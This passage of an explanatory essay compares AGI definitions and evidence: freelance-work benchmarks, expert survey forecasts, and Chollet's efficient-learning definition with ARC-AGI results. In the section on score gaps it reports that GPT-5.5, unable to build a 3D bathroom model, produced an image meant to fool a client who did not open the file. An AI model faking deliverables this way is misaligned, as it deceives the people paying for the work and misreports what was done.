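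At launch the best system, an agent called Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects. GPT-5 completed 1.7%. The projects Manus completed were also cheaper than average, worth $1,720 together, or 1.2% of the total value. Over a third of the AI systems' submissions were incomplete, including a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. About 18% had corrupted files.

By July 2026 Fable 5 led the leaderboard of Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* with 15.8%, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 with 8.3% and GPT-5.5 with 6.3%. This was a sixfold increase in less than a year, but the newer systems also had more help. Systems tested at launch could spend at most $30 per project. Fable 5 could spend $150 and work for up to 24 hours, with over 30 professional programs and a second AI agent to criticise its work before submission. Some of the improvement must be due to this help, but the models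 matter too, since Opus 4.8 scored about half as much as Fable 5 in the same harness, with a smaller budget but cheaper processing.

### Why the scores are so far apart

GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% on GDPval and 6.3% on the RLI. The obvious explanation for the gap is that a project has many parts and all of them have to be good enough. If a project had ten parts and a system did each one acceptably 85% of the time, independently of the others, it would do all ten acceptably about 20% of the time.

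If this explanation is right, longer projects should be harder. On GDPval, models did best on tasks that take people under two hours and steadily worse as the tasks got longer. But the Center for AI Safety found no such decline on the RLI, where success rates stayed flat or rose slightly with the time a professional needed. Models could take minutes to finish some digital art and coding projects that would take a person hours, yet they failed at jobs that are quick for a skilled person, such as transcribing music. Length alone therefore can't explain most of the gap.

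The kind of work probably explains more. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval's tasks as work such as writing, web search and administration, which occur in many professions and suit language models well. The RLI has much more design, video and 3D modelling, and it excludes the writing projects on which those models would do best. To model a ring or a building correctly, a system has to check its work from several angles and notice mistakes. GPT-5.5 failed to produce a proper 3D model of a bathroom, so it used an image generator to make a picture of the room that would fool a client who didn't open the model.

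Missing context matters too, but neither GDPval nor the RLI shows whether a system can find out what a vague client wants. GDPval's requests give the worker nearly all the context. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut them to 42% of their length on average, leaving out hints such as where to find the data or how to approach the problem, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out what it needed to know. The RLI's briefs come from real projects and leave more decisions to the freelancer. But the RLI's researchers made sure that the brief and files contained enough information to finish the work, and they excluded projects that required asking the client questions.

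Preferring a piece of work is also different from accepting it. A GDPval grader comparing two mediocre drawings can prefer the machine's even if no venue could use it. Work can also lose the comparison and still be usable. When Patwardhan and colleagues asked experts to look again at work by GPT-5 that had lost, the most common verdict was that it was usable but worse than the human version, so a busy client might have accepted it. The RLI doesn't give credit for such work either, since its standard is "at least as good as the professional" as well as "acceptable". Its stricter rule mainly prevents a machine from succeeding by beating a poor piece of human work.

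### Tasks, projects and jobs

A task produces one result, such as the drawing of the stage. A project is everything a client pays for at once, such as the new ring design with all its files and pictures. A job also includes deciding what needs doing, dealing with other people, and being responsible when things go wrong. The band's technician has to draw the stage, but also notice that tonight's venue has too few monitors, persuade the singers to share one, and replace a dead microphone during a song.

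GDPval measures tasks and the RLI measures projects, so neither measures whole jobs. The 220 published GDPval tasks involve only 14% (208) of the 1,470 separate tasks that Patwardhan and colleagues count in the O*NET data they used. The GDPval tasks also exclude work that depends on private information, a company's own software or talking to colleagues.

Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed both tests for Epoch AI, a research organisation. They expect systems with higher scores to be more useful in practice, but they argue that because the tasks are so self-contained, even a very high score wouldn't imply that machines could take over whole digital professions. This seems right, and it also applies to the RLI. Its projects are larger, but they leave out talking to clients, which freelancers have to do to stay in business.

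Tests of separate tasks don't necessarily add up to a test of a whole job. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) draws on over 60,000 judgments by experienced workers on more than 6,000 tasks from O*NET. It found that AI improved gradually over a broad range of work, with little sign of sudden jumps in a few areas. But it covered only text tasks that a language model could plausibly do. Rising scores on those tasks don't show that AI is getting better at the rest of a job, which employers still need someone to do.

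### What happens outside the tests

A high score on GDPval does not even guarantee a large saving on the tasks it includes. GPT-5 produced its work about 90 times faster than the professionals did. But someone has to check it, and has to do the task themselves if it isn't good enough. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated that a professional needs 404 minutes for an average published task and 109 minutes to judge a machine's attempt. They put GPT-5's win rate at 39%, so on average the professional has to do the task anyway 61% of the time:

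4.5 minutes for GPT-5 + 109 minutes of checking + 0.61 × 404 minutes of human work ≈ 360 minutes.

The professional saves 44 minutes, which makes the work only 1.12 times faster. The older GPT-4o won 12.5% of the time, and using it would have taken the professional longer than working without it.

Better models improve this, but the time spent checking soon becomes the limit. Even if GPT-5's work were always good enough, the same task would still take about 114 minutes, making the professional about 3.6 times faster. Many people could lose their jobs, but offices would still need people. The estimate of the speedup may be slightly low, since people get quicker at checking with practice and offices check human work too. However, it ignores the harm from disastrous mistakes. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing attempts as catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and advice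 to commit fraud.

Evidence from the wider economy is harder to interpret. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that close to 53% of the population had adopted generative AI within three years of its mass-market launch, faster than the personal computer or the internet. It also estimates that Americans get $172 billion a year of value from generative AI beyond what they pay. These figures are good evidence that people find the systems useful, but they don't measure how much labour the systems replace, because people also use chatbots for things they wouldn't have paid anyone to do.

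Job cuts are closer to what the labour reading is about. The Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* cites a count by the consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas of more than 100,000 job cuts that companies attributed to AI in the first half of 2026. The real number could be higher, because companies can stop hiring without announcing why, or lower, because AI is a more flattering explanation for layoffs than falling sales. These announcements also don't show that a machine now does the work.

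Most of the RLI's projects came from Upwork. *Work at the Frontier*, joint research with Upwork that OpenAI published in November 2026, found that demand for freelance services was shifting, and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. So at least some clients responded to AI by buying more human work. OpenAI has an obvious interest in that finding, and AI-related projects could grow while freelancers lose work elsewhere on the site. Still, the finding is a reason not to treat the share of old projects a machine can complete as a forecast of how many freelancers will lose their work.

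Slow substitution for human labour isn't evidence that an AI system lacks ability. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that electricity, aircraft and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy because laws, habits and procedures had to change first.

Some delays in adoption do reflect limits in an AI system's abilities, though. Suppose a firm can't use a system until someone writes down every unwritten rule in the office. A capable new employee would pick up most of those rules within a few weeks by watching people. If the system can't do this, the delay is partly due to a real gap in its abilities, and GPT-5's trouble with shortened requests suggests that it had such a gap. We can learn about intelligence from slow adoption only if we know why it is slow.

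### Learned skills and unpaid abilities

Two AI systems could deliver equally good versions of the engagement ring and get the same score on the RLI, even if they had learned to make it in very different ways. One might have trained on thousands of jewellery designs, with experts correcting its mistakes. The other might never have encountered 3D design software before and have taught itself from the manual during the 24 hours it had for the project. An employer who needs rings has no reason to care about this difference, but it matters a great deal to someone who thinks AGI is a new step in intelligence.

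Keeping the tests secret helps only a little. Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 of their 240 projects private so that developers can't train on them. But a developer can still train on other projects of the same kind, and a company that sells AI to businesses has good reason to. OpenAI says Astra's professional skills come partly from targeted training for professional settings. Such training is a sensible way to make a useful product, but it makes a high score weaker evidence that the system could learn a new profession on its own.

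Mazeika and colleagues think success across enough kinds of work would still be a sign of general intelligence. An AI system that could do all current remote work "without overfitting", meaning without being narrowly fitted to the test, would probably have many of people's general mental skills. Unlike a tractor or a calculator, it could take on new jobs as they appeared.

This is a good argument, since it is hard to see how a system could do all remote work without being able to handle many surprises. But "without overfitting" is a demanding condition, and a score can't show whether a system meets it. A developer could reach a high score by training separately for each of the RLI's 23 categories of work. To check, one would have to test whether the system can learn paid work that didn't exist when its developers trained it, with no more preparation than a human beginner gets.

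Tests of paid work also miss any ability that nobody pays for. Almost every toddler learns a first language after hearing far fewer words than a language model is trained on, but learning to talk is not a paid job. A machine that could learn a language as a toddler does would be a major scientific advance. But if it then wrote no better than existing models, it would score no higher than they do on GDPval or the RLI.

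## Expert surveys that ask about tasks and about occupations

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has been asking AI researchers when machines will be able to do everything that people do. It asks some of them about every task and others about every occupation. The answers are decades apart, even though the two questions seem to describe almost the same event. The surveys are therefore a useful experiment on how much a forecast of AGI depends on the wording of the question.

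The question about tasks concerns "high-level machine intelligence", which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues define in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The question about occupations concerns "full automation of labor", the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions come with instructions to ignore cases where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to consider whether automation is feasible, not whether it is adopted.

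Both definitions fit the reading of AGI as a substitute for human labour. They are stricter than the definition in OpenAI's charter because they cover all work instead of most and require machines to be cheaper than human workers. Neither requires a new kind of intelligence, or even a single system that can do everything.

### How the 2023 survey worked

In October 2023, AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published the year before at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal, offering them $50 to take part. An earlier version of the paper, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), reports that 2,778 people replied, or 15% of those with working addresses. To keep the survey short, AI Impacts gave most questions to random subsets of respondents. The tasks question got 1,714 usable answers and the occupations question got 774. Because the subsets were random, the two groups should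 have held similar views about AI, so a large difference between their answers probably comes from the questions or from what respondents read just before them.

Half the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the chance of the event to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the chance that it would happen within 10, 20, and 40 or 50 years. The researchers fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three answers to estimate that person's probability for every year. They then averaged these probabilities across respondents for each year. The headline date is the year in which the average reaches 50%.

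Suppose three respondents put the chance of full automation by 2050 at 95%, 45% and 10%. The average is 50%, so 2050 becomes the group's date, even though one respondent is almost sure it will have happened by then and another thinks it very unlikely.

The surveys have produced these dates for even odds:

| Survey taken | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
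| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The first three rows come from Grace and colleagues. The last comes from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey that AI Impacts published in September 2026. That survey used the answers of 1,580 researchers. AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues it recruits from. The answers were also more than 18 months old when they were published, so even the newest row shows what researchers expected before the models of 2025 and 2026.

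### Why the gap is a puzzle

Machines that can do every task can do every occupation, unless an occupation includes something that isn't a task. The date experts forecast for all occupations should therefore be hardly later than the date they forecast for all tasks. If anything it should be earlier, because some tasks belong to no occupation, so machines could do every paid job before they could do every task. Grace and colleagues call the gap between the two forecasts surprising and say they don't know what explains it.

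Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found the gap between tasks and occupations in the raw answers from 2023, so it isn't a side effect of the averaging. Among people who gave years, the median answer for a 50% chance was 20 years for tasks and 70 for occupations. Among people who gave probabilities, the median chance of success within 20 years was 30% for tasks and 2% for occupations.

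Because of the averaging, however, 2116 is roughly the date where two opposing groups balance, rather than one that a typical researcher had in mind. Adamczewski found that a large group thought full automation of occupations was nearly certain by 2080 or 2100, while another gave it almost no chance by then. Some respondents wrote "never" or "infinity" instead of a number of years, which Grace and colleagues entered as 100 million years.

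The gap between the two forecasts also grows with the probability. They reach 10% in 2027 for tasks and 2037 for occupations, but 80% in 2110 for tasks and, by the original method, 2843 for occupations. Much of the difference therefore comes from people who think the full automation of labour will take centuries or never happen. The tasks question didn't divide people so sharply, although random assignment should have put just as many sceptics in that group, so something about the occupations question seems to make people more sceptical.

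### Possible explanations

One possible explanation for the later date for occupations is the set of questions that came just before. Respondents first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. They had therefore just thought about a hard job when they were asked about "every" occupation, and machines can do every occupation only when they can do the hardest one. Respondents asked about "every task" might have pictured typical tasks instead. If so, the later date may be the more carefully considered one.

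Small changes in a question's format affect the answers. When asked about tasks, people who gave years put even odds 17 years away, while people who gave probabilities put them 34 years away, though both formats ask for the same beliefs. That 17-year difference is still much smaller than the 69-year difference between tasks and occupations.

Another difference is that only the tasks question included an instruction to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". This can't explain much of the gap between the answers, though the occupations group may have been allowing for wars or economic collapse. On average, respondents gave a 34.7% chance of machines doing every task within 20 years and a 12.3% chance for every occupation. For disruption alone to explain that gap, the occupations group would have to think it about 65% likely within those 20 years, even if it always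 stopped progress completely.

Grace and colleagues also suggest that people may think of physical work when they hear "occupation" but not when they hear "task". The other answers give this only weak support. Respondents thought machines would probably be able to fold laundry within ten years and install the wiring in a new house within 17, well before the date for all tasks. The jobs they expected to go last were mostly not manual either. The most common category was computing and mathematics, followed by science, healthcare, management, and the arts and media. (AI researchers, asked which jobs would survive longest, most often named jobs rather like their own.)

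Some respondents may have been thinking about adoption despite the instruction. AI Impacts (2022) asked how likely it was that full automation of labor "will happen" within a given period, which sounds more like a change in the economy than a fact about what engineers could build. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) make the same mistake in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, where they describe the occupations forecast as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. Language models drafted most of that report, and the people who checked it missed the error.

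Adoption is a better explanation than physical work for the split in the answers. Someone who expects society to keep human judges and priests forever could easily answer "never" when asked about every occupation, even after reading the instruction to consider only feasibility. The same person might readily believe that a machine could write a better judgment or sermon.

It is also possible that respondents meant what they said, because they see a job as more than its tasks. They might expect machines to handle any assignment decades before they can be left in charge of a whole job. This explanation assumes that respondents read "task" narrowly, as people sometimes do. Taken literally, the tasks question also covers noticing a problem and deciding what to do about it. If this explanation is right, the date for tasks is the wrong one to quote in an argument about replacing workers.

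The lead-in and respondents' thoughts about adoption probably explain a good part of the gap, though the surveys don't measure how much. AI Impacts could find out more by asking some respondents about all occupations without the lead-in, and by asking others both questions together and having them explain any large difference between their dates.

### Other definitions of AGI

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in industry and forecasters with strong records. LEAP's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*, published in June 2026, gives 2050 as the median expert's date for AGI. AGI here means AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

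The panel's median date of 2050 is close to AI Impacts' date for tasks, but it assumes that most panelists will agree, at some point before 2100, that AGI exists. The panel's median estimate of the chance of this was 80%. Someone who gave both median answers would therefore see a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%), and would reach even odds only some years later.

The panel's definition is about occupations, but its date is far from 2098. This is some evidence for the physical-work explanation, since the panel excludes jobs that are mainly physical. The evidence isn't strong, because LEAP also surveyed different people more than a year later, after a lot of progress in AI.

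Questions that depend on what panelists will agree about are easy to misreport. The average expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted that 23% of panelists would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" path. The institute's report gave this as a 23% probability of rapid progress. A critic objected in the discussion of the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, and the institute later corrected the report. The two claims are very different, because someone sure that exactly 23% of panelists would choose "rapid" would also be sure that most of them wouldn't.

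Metaculus, a forecasting website, defines AGI by sets of tests. On 26 July 2026, its expected date was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". Sarma and colleagues note that forecasts of this kind have moved from about 50 years away to about five, even where the criteria include robotics. A system could pass all the tests and still be unable to replace any worker. Most of the 70-year gap between 2028 and 2098 is therefore not due to disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

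Some definitions also allow respondents to say that AGI already exists. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, covers a poll of 103 researchers that the website Cybernews ran in October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't originally trained for. Of those polled, 22.3% said AGI already existed, while 52.4% said it would take a fundamental breakthrough. The condition about untrained tasks brings this definition closer to the leap reading than the others, but "a wide range" of tasks is much less than "every" task, and the sample is small.

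AI Impacts does ask about one kind of leap, from human level to far beyond it. Respondents were asked to suppose that machines could already do every task better and more cheaply than people. Grace and colleagues report a median estimate of a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of that point, and a 60% chance within thirty. So the median researcher thought machines would probably far surpass people eventually, but saw this as a separate event that could come many years after machines became able to replace human work.

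### Comparing two forecasts

Before comparing two dates for AGI, a reader should ask:

- Do machines have to do every job, most jobs, or a list of tests?
- Does physical work count, and do the machines have to be cheaper than people?
- Is the forecast about what engineers could build, what firms will adopt, or what a panel will agree has happened?
- Does the date mark even odds, and does it assume that something else happens first?
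- Who answered, and when?

Who is asked matters even when the wording is identical. In the 2023 survey, researchers who did their first degree in Asia expected machines to do every task 11 years sooner than other respondents did.

It also helps to check whether the same survey produced another date, because Adamczewski found that the forecast for tasks gets far more publicity than the one for occupations. Grace (2022) admitted in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* that her headline figure "biasedly" left out the occupations data. Adamczewski combines the two questions and uses the median of people's probabilities instead of the average, which gives even odds by 2073. Combining the questions makes it harder to pick whichever date suits an argument, but it makes sense only if both are about the same event. If people read one as a question about ability and the other as a question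 about adoption, 2073 is not a forecast for either.

Changes in the answers to a single question are easier to interpret. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date moved 13 years earlier for tasks and 48 years earlier for occupations, so researchers came to expect faster progress whichever question they were asked.

Better definitions would not remove all the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues point out that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. In the 2023 survey, researchers all read the same definition before estimating the chance that machines would do every task within 40 years. About one in seven said 10% or less, and about as many said 95% or more.

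## Chollet's definition and the ARC-AGI tests: intelligence as efficient learning

Most definitions in the expert surveys require machines to reach a certain level of performance on a list of tasks or jobs. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that reaching such a level can't show that a machine is intelligent, because developers can get it there with enough preparation. He instead defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how little preparation a system needs to become good at something new. This is probably the best-known version of the leap reading. Between March and September 2026, the best score on the latest test based on this definition rose from 0.5% to 99.9%, although the second figure depends heavily on the software around the model.

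### How developers buy skill

Built-in knowledge is one way to give a program skill. If an engineer solves a type of IQ question and writes the method into a program, the program will answer such questions perfectly. Chollet says the program is no more intelligent than the ink and paper of a written proof, because the engineer did all the thinking.

Developers can also increase a program's skill by giving it more data. Chollet imagines a program that stores every situation it encounters and the right response to it, then handles a new situation by copying the response to the most similar stored one. With enough stored situations, this program could master any video game, but it would never get better at handling situations unlike those it had stored. His real example is OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of play. It could use only 16 of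 the game's more than 100 characters. Once the public could play against it, people who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

Skill is much better evidence of intelligence in people than in machines. People aren't born knowing chess and can't play it for 45,000 years, so a strong player must have learned efficiently. Chollet uses this point to answer the complaint that researchers redraw the line between machine and human after every advance. He argues that winning at chess never showed intelligence in a machine, because the machine didn't acquire the skill the way a person has to. His argument is convincing for chess, but a sceptic could say the same after any success, so Chollet also needs to say in advance what would count as evidence of intelligence.

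### The definition

Chollet's answer is a formula. With some detail left out, a system's intelligence at one task is

intelligence = skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience).

- Skill is how well the system performs after practising.
- Generalization difficulty, from 0 to 1, is how far the final test differs from what the system's practice and built-in knowledge prepared it for.
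- Prior knowledge, also from 0 to 1, is how much of a solution the system contained before it started practising.
- Experience is the amount of useful new information the system receives during practice. If a slow learner needs the same lesson ten times, all ten count.

He then weights each task by how much we value it and takes an average over a chosen range of tasks.

Chollet measures everything except skill by the lengths of computer programs. To measure a system's prior knowledge of a task, he takes the shortest program that does the task well enough and calculates how much less we would have to write if we could copy parts from the system's starting state. If we would have to write 30% less, the prior knowledge is 0.3.

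Chollet illustrates generalization difficulty with a system that labels points on a line. In training, it learns that −0.75 is a "no" and 0.15 is a "yes". The shortest rule that fits is "yes if above zero", but it fails in the test, where −0.1 is a "yes". A longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one labels −0.1 correctly. If the short rule had also worked in the test, the generalization difficulty would have been zero, and the task could not have shown any intelligence.

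Suppose, with invented numbers, that two systems learn the same new board game. Both end up winning 80% of their games against the same opponents, so we set their skill at 0.8. Both face a generalization difficulty of 0.5 and start with prior knowledge of 0.1. The first needs 3.9 units of experience, nearly four times the information in a solution, while the second needs 0.9.

First system: 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 3.9) = 0.1

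Second system: 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.4

The second system is four times as intelligent at this task, though someone watching them play might see no difference. A third program might play equally well without practice because its makers wrote a complete strategy into it. Nothing in the test would be new to that program, so its generalization difficulty and its intelligence at the game would both be zero.

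Nobody can do this calculation for a real system, since there is no general method for finding the shortest program that does something. Chollet offers the formula mainly as a guide to building tests, and he says other definitions may be valid too. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but questions whether everything people mean by the word reduces to it. This doubt seems reasonable, because an old doctor may learn slowly but draw expertly on forty years of cases, and most people would call that intelligence.

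Chollet also argues that general intelligence comes in degrees, over some range of tasks, and that the human range has limits. People are good at finding the shortest route through a few points on a map, but at finding the longest route they do worse than the very simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. His definition therefore allows for a machine to approach human efficiency in small steps, without a sudden jump, and still end up very different from earlier AI.

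### Why automating every job need not be AGI

Chollet and Mike Knoop founded ARC Prize, which runs tests based on this definition. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* says that automating most economically valuable work is a useful goal but an incorrect measure of intelligence.

Suppose a company trains a separate system for each of 1,000 occupations, using millions of hours of recorded work, until every system does its job better than people do. In the formula, these systems have high skill but an enormous amount of experience, and the generalization difficulty is low because the recordings cover nearly everything that comes up. They would count as AGI under OpenAI's charter but not under Chollet's definition.

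It is less clear that anyone could automate every job this way. Chollet cites a driving project in which 30 million training situations weren't enough to teach a conventional learning system to drive.

Chollet leaves open which tasks his formula includes and how much to value each, so someone could combine the two readings by applying it to paid occupations alone.

### The grid puzzles: ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

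Chollet published his first test, now called ARC-AGI-1, with the 2019 paper. It consists of 1,000 puzzles made of coloured grids. In each puzzle, the solver sees about three pairs of grids, each showing a grid before and after a change. The solver has to work out the rule and draw the result for a new grid, with every cell correct. In one puzzle, a diagonal line continues until it hits an obstacle and bounces off. In another, the answer is whichever shape appears most often.

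Each part of this design is meant to control something in the formula. Everyone gets the same few examples, so experience is equal. Every puzzle has its own rule, so practising on other puzzles should help little. The puzzles assume only "core knowledge", which children have without much teaching. It includes knowing that objects persist, that some things are inside others, and how to count small numbers.

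The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by trying combinations of handwritten operations. In 2024 the best entry reached 53.5% by training a model further on each puzzle's examples while solving it. OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on a different hidden set in December 2024. According to Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, models from three companies had passed 90% by the end of 2025.

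ARC Prize (2025) had by then launched ARC-AGI-2, which keeps the grids but requires longer reasoning. A solver may have to apply several rules in order, or work out from the examples what a symbol stands for. People need about 300 seconds for an average puzzle, compared with 30 seconds on ARC-AGI-1. The best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24%.

*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that a harness raised the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, but also raised the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of results on the tests, found that systems with similar accuracy could differ more than a thousandfold in cost efficiency. A score alone therefore doesn't show how much computing a system needed to reach it.

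Chollet and colleagues also found signs that models had seen a lot of ARC material in training. They gave another Google model, Gemini 3 Deep Think, grids of numbers without mentioning ARC or colours. In its reasoning, the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours those numbers represent in ARC. They couldn't determine whether the exposure to ARC material was deliberate or how much it had helped. Developers could go further by having a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, and train on the successful reasoning. The hidden puzzles would then no longer be very new to it.

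A correct grid doesn't show that the solver has learned a rule it could use elsewhere. *PotARCin* (2026) therefore examines whether models that infer a rule can reuse it in closely related applications. Aguilera Briones worries more broadly that tests so closely tied to one kind of puzzle may measure a talent for that kind of puzzle.

### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

In 2019 Chollet suggested letting the test-taker ask for new examples and get feedback, and measuring how much feedback it needed. ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, develops this idea into 135 small video games. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes games in which the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can use some combination of five keys, an undo button and a click. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar pictures, and nothing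 happens until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help.

In the grid puzzles, the solver gets all the evidence at the start and knows what kind of answer to produce. In ARC-AGI-3, a player has to find the evidence by trying things out, decide what the goal probably is, and plan a series of moves. The first level of each game is easy and works as a tutorial. Later levels combine what the player has learned so far. To check against lucky guessing, the designers had a program play a million random moves. The program wasn't supposed to win any level after the first.

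ARC Prize tested candidate games on 486 members of the public in San Francisco, with ten people attempting each game. It kept a game only if at least two of the ten completed every level. Its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that somebody has beaten each game, not that a typical person could beat them all.

The human baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it. If five people finish a level, the baseline is the third-best result. It excludes people who gave up, so it represents a typical successful player.

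### How ARC-AGI-3 scores a game

For each level the AI completes, the score is

level score = (human baseline actions ÷ AI actions)².

If the AI needs twice as many actions as the baseline, it scores 25%. Beating the baseline earns a small bonus, capped so that one lucky shortcut can't distort the average. An action is anything that affects the game, so the AI can think for any length of time between moves without losing points.

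Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1, the second a weight of 2, and so on up to 5. Here is an invented result for such a game:

| Level | Weight | Human baseline | AI actions | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 25 | 64% |
| 3 | 3 | 30 | 60 | 25% |
| 4 | 4 | 40 | 100 | 16% |
| 5 | 5 | 50 | not completed | 0% |

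The weights add up to 15, so the score for the game is

(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.64 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.16 + 5 × 0) ÷ 15 ≈ 24%.

The AI completed four of the five levels but earned less than a quarter of the points. The overall score is the average across all games. A score of 30% could mean that an AI finished every level with about 1.8 times as many actions as people needed, or that it played 30% of the games as efficiently as people and failed the rest completely.

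### From 0.5% to 62.7%

The best model at release was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0.50% according to the April revision of the paper. Newer models did no better that spring. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 replays to find out why. Models often identified what an action did but not how to use it to win. They also mistook new games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5, for example, treated a game about combining keys as the arcade game Breakout. In another game, Opus 4.7 won the first level in 37 actions while wrongly assuming that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing and matching shapes, and the model never recovered. The first win alone would have looked like learning, which is a good argument for testing models on several levels.

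Scores then rose quickly. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the same basic conditions, where its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 7.8%.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra developed a compact notation for each game, recording where things were, what the controls did, and which moves should come next. In a separate experiment, Astra had a tool for running code and played a maze game with guards and patrols. It wrote a program for navigation, then others for combat and for predicting where the patrols would go. This looks much more like learning a game than Opus 4.7's lucky success on the first level.

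### Two harnesses, two scores

ARC Prize also tested Astra with a second harness, the Provider Adapter, and the best score rose to 99.9%. With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. With the Provider Adapter, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from earlier moves, and the software compresses the history when it gets too long. Both are general features of OpenAI's service and contain no advice about the games.

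ARC Prize ran both versions with different settings for how much the model reasons:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the Provider Adapter, Astra did almost as well at the lowest setting as at the highest. So most of the points it lost with the Standard harness were probably due to it losing track of what it had already worked out.

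TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two models used different harnesses. The fair comparison is Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%. OpenAI also had an argument for the other conditions. Its *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that keeping the reasoning and compressing the history roughly tripled Sol's score.

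Chollet accepts part of this argument. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he considers general settings available to every customer fair, but rules out harnesses built for the test. An early experiment shows why he rules these out. With a harness that researchers had developed on a few public games, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but stayed at 0% on another.

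The Standard harness is better for comparing companies, since every model gets the same help. But the Provider Adapter is closer to the conditions for the human players, who could remember more than their notes between moves. Its 99.9% therefore seems the more relevant score for judging whether a system learns a game as efficiently as a person does. ARC Prize still thinks a future AGI should be able to pass with the Standard harness.

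At the maximum setting with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average it used 51.7% fewer. ARC Prize hadn't expected this, because it had thought that even an AI system that could solve the games might need far more exploration than a person.

Astra was efficient but expensive. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game plus small bonuses. Chollet's formula leaves out computing costs, though he suggests other versions could include them.

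### Could Astra have practised?

Low action counts show efficient learning only if the games were new to Astra. A company could generate thousands of games in the style of ARC-AGI-3 and train a model on them. The ARC-AGI-3 paper acknowledges this risk and says that the official leaderboard will focus on systems that were not specially prepared for the test.

Its main protection is that the games used for scoring are hidden, which ARC Prize claims makes them impossible to memorise. The hidden games are also harder than the 25 public ones and have mostly different rules. This is a good answer to the charge that models memorise particular games, though there is a small risk that the 55 games used for Astra's score could leak, because ARC Prize has to send them through the companies' own systems. But as with the Remote Labor Index, secrecy doesn't stop a company from training on similar material,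 and outsiders can't easily check whether it did.

If Astra did practise on such games, its low action counts leave out most of its experience. Chollet wrote in his 2019 paper that systems with more built-in knowledge than a test assumes shouldn't take that test. Applied strictly, this rule would probably exclude every large language model. But most of the human players had presumably played video games before too.

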